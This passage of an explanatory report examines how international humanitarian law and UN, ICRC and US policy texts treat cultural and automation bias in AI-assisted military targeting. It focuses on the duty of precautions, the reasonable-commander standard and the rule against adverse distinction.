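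### Why precautions matter most

SIPRI argues that a biased misidentification doesn't automatically violate distinction. Much depends on whether the people responsible could have foreseen the bias and whether they took feasible precautions. If operators act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or verifying the target further, SIPRI would call that a breach of precautions rather than of distinction. In the wedding example, the operator's failure to ask the interpreter would matter more than the wrong label.

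The duty to take precautions is also easier to apply to unconscious bias, because nobody has to prove that the operator meant any harm. A negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough. The duty starts well before the attack, and SIPRI says it arguably covers the design of the system, so developers who collected all their data from Western media might already have breached it. Bruun and Bo conclude that measures against bias may be legally required as well as good practice.

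The word "feasible" weakens the duty to verify. An operator who has 72 seconds per decision can't spend a minute with an interpreter every time. If a court considered only what was feasible for the operator, an army could reduce its legal duties by giving operators less time. SIPRI says that speed and scale must not take away the conditions users need to cross-check an output. That seems right, since the commander who sets the pace is also planning attacks and so has a duty to verify. It is less clear how far that duty binds a junior analyst who confirms a label but neither plans nor decides on the strike.

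SIPRI leaves several other questions open:

- How certain must people be when they use AI to verify a target, and what other evidence do they need? Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules, presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't put a percentage on doubt.
- How specific must a target profile be? Some experts think the law requires an individual assessment of each person or object, while others think it gives armies broad discretion.
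- Do precautions require several rounds of verification with deliberate checks for bias? SIPRI wants states to say.

These arguments come from the legal literature, five interviews and a workshop in which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. They are a careful reading of the law, but a court could disagree.

### The reasonable commander

Courts also need a way to judge commanders who acted on incomplete information. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that military advantage should be weighed against civilian harm as a "reasonable military commander" would weigh them. The committee expected commanders with different doctrines and national histories to disagree in close cases. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available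 information, could have expected.

There is a good case for this standard. Suppose one commander attacks only when the evidence gives a 95% chance that a target is military, and another attacks at 60%. After 20 strikes each, the first will have hit about one wrong target and the second about eight. A court that looked only at the result of one mistaken strike couldn't tell the two commanders apart, so it has to ask what each knew at the time. Other officers can help because they know how little a night camera shows and which checks a headquarters can make.

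But those officers may share the commander's assumptions. If a whole army has learned that only fighters travel before dawn, a panel of its officers may find it reasonable to treat a convoy like the one in Uruzgan as hostile. Their agreement would look like strong support for the commander, even though they learned the belief in the same briefings. Choosing officers from other countries might help, but not if their armies trained with the commander's.

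Defenders can reply that "reasonable" doesn't mean "usual". The *Galić* test requires a well-informed person, so a court could ask a local witness how many ordinary families travel before dawn. According to SIPRI, an army's discretion ends when an unreasonable targeting criterion leads to foreseeable and systematic errors. A commander might be excused for the first such mistake, but the next commander has a much weaker excuse once an inquiry has explained it to the whole force. However, this gives an army that rarely investigates its strikes an easier defence, unless the court finds that it should have investigated them.

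The standard can also miss bias that appears only across many decisions. Suppose reasonable commanders require from 60% to 80% certainty before a strike, and one officer requires 80% for members of one ethnic group but 60% for members of another. Each decision falls within that range, so a court that examined the strikes one at a time might find nothing wrong.

The rule against "adverse distinction" fits this case better. It prohibits unfavourable treatment based on characteristics such as race, religion or sex. Under the test SIPRI describes, a force breaks the rule if it treats some people worse than others in a relevantly similar situation because of such a characteristic, without an objective and reasonable justification. The officer's two thresholds would probably fail this test. The rule clearly protects people a force already holds, such as prisoners of war, but lawyers disagree about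 whether it also covers targeting. SIPRI asks states to clarify this. It thinks that even if the rule doesn't cover targeting, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians arguably requires states to prevent discriminatory effects.

### What the international texts demand

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, isn't legally binding. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to minimise unintended bias in AI capabilities. Neither commitment addresses the cultural bias of the person reading the output. An officer could learn from the training how often a detector is wrong and still believe that loose clothing means a hidden rifle.

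The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems addresses "unintended bias, including bias in data sets" and automation bias in separate items of its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). The draft says that states should prevent and mitigate both as much as possible. Other items call for training, understandable screens, and testing that includes realistic simulations.

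According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the earlier phrase was "detect, correct or mitigate". "Detect" made it clearer that somebody has to look for bias. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots prefers the term "algorithmic bias", which would describe the software problem more exactly. But it would exclude an operator's unconscious prejudice, which the broader wording could cover because that prejudice is also unintended.

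Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, objects to the word "mitigate". He argues that international law requires states to eliminate discrimination, and that a promise to mitigate bias makes an absolute duty sound optional. The objection is fair when a state finds discrimination and merely reduces it. But SIPRI says nobody can remove all bias from an AI system, so a state with a duty to eliminate discrimination would still need a way to tell unlawful discrimination from an unavoidable difference in error rates.

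In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the references to bias. In the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia welcomes the safeguards on bias in the revised draft of 3 September. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. Austria later complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December draft is therefore a guide to the negotiations rather than to the agreed wording.

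The draft's bigger limitation is that it covers only autonomous weapons, so its item on automation bias doesn't apply to people whose job is to interpret AI advice.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. They couldn't target a civilian bus that soldiers use for a day, since it may be carrying civilians again when the weapon arrives. These limits would prevent many biased classifications of people by autonomous weapons, but a human operator could still make the same mistake.

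None of this is yet a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty there. Türkiye also said, according to a UN transcript, that it doesn't think the September report's references to human judgment create new legal standards.

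The General Assembly has dealt with military AI more broadly. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the 2025 resolution on the subject passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva where states can share their views. These talks could cover decision-support systems, but they don't oblige any army to train or test its operators.

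### What the American texts demand

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't extend to decision-support systems, so it can cover a missile but not the program that suggested its target.

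Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the software shapes the choice before the human sees it. In their view, the Pentagon could overlook this influence by answering that a human still makes the decision and that the laws of war apply to it. They want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. They also want operators to review every such target carefully at each stage, and the military to keep readable logs and conduct legal reviews of the software. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, when they warned that human approval may not be enough. Logs would help investigators after a mistake like the one in Minab. A rule requiring careful review would achieve less if nobody counts the errors reviewers catch.

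The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 orders benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models, mainly out of concern that developers have given them ideological leanings. A model could pass even if its users interpreted the same answer differently for different ethnic groups. The American document that comes closest to addressing the operator's own bias is the Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm, which isn't mainly about AI. It called for measures against mistaken identification, including measures against confirmation bias. But by the time of the war with Iran, the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who did this kind of work.

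| Text | Bias about people | Trust in the machine | What it requires someone to test or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Minimise unintended bias in AI | Train users and approvers about automation bias | The AI system |
| UN expert group's draft, December 2025 | Prevent and mitigate unintended bias | Prevent and mitigate automation bias | The weapon, including in realistic simulations |
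| Directive 3000.09 | Minimise unintended bias in AI | Train operators in the system's limits | The weapon |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Avoid ideological bias in models | Not its main concern | The model's "objectivity" |

An army could meet all the testing requirements in the table without comparing how its operators treat different groups. The UN draft comes closest to requiring this comparison because it calls for realistic simulations, and a realistic simulation of a weapon includes the people who decide when to use it. States could use the next two years to require that these simulations record operators' errors separately for each group, and then apply the same test to systems that only give advice.
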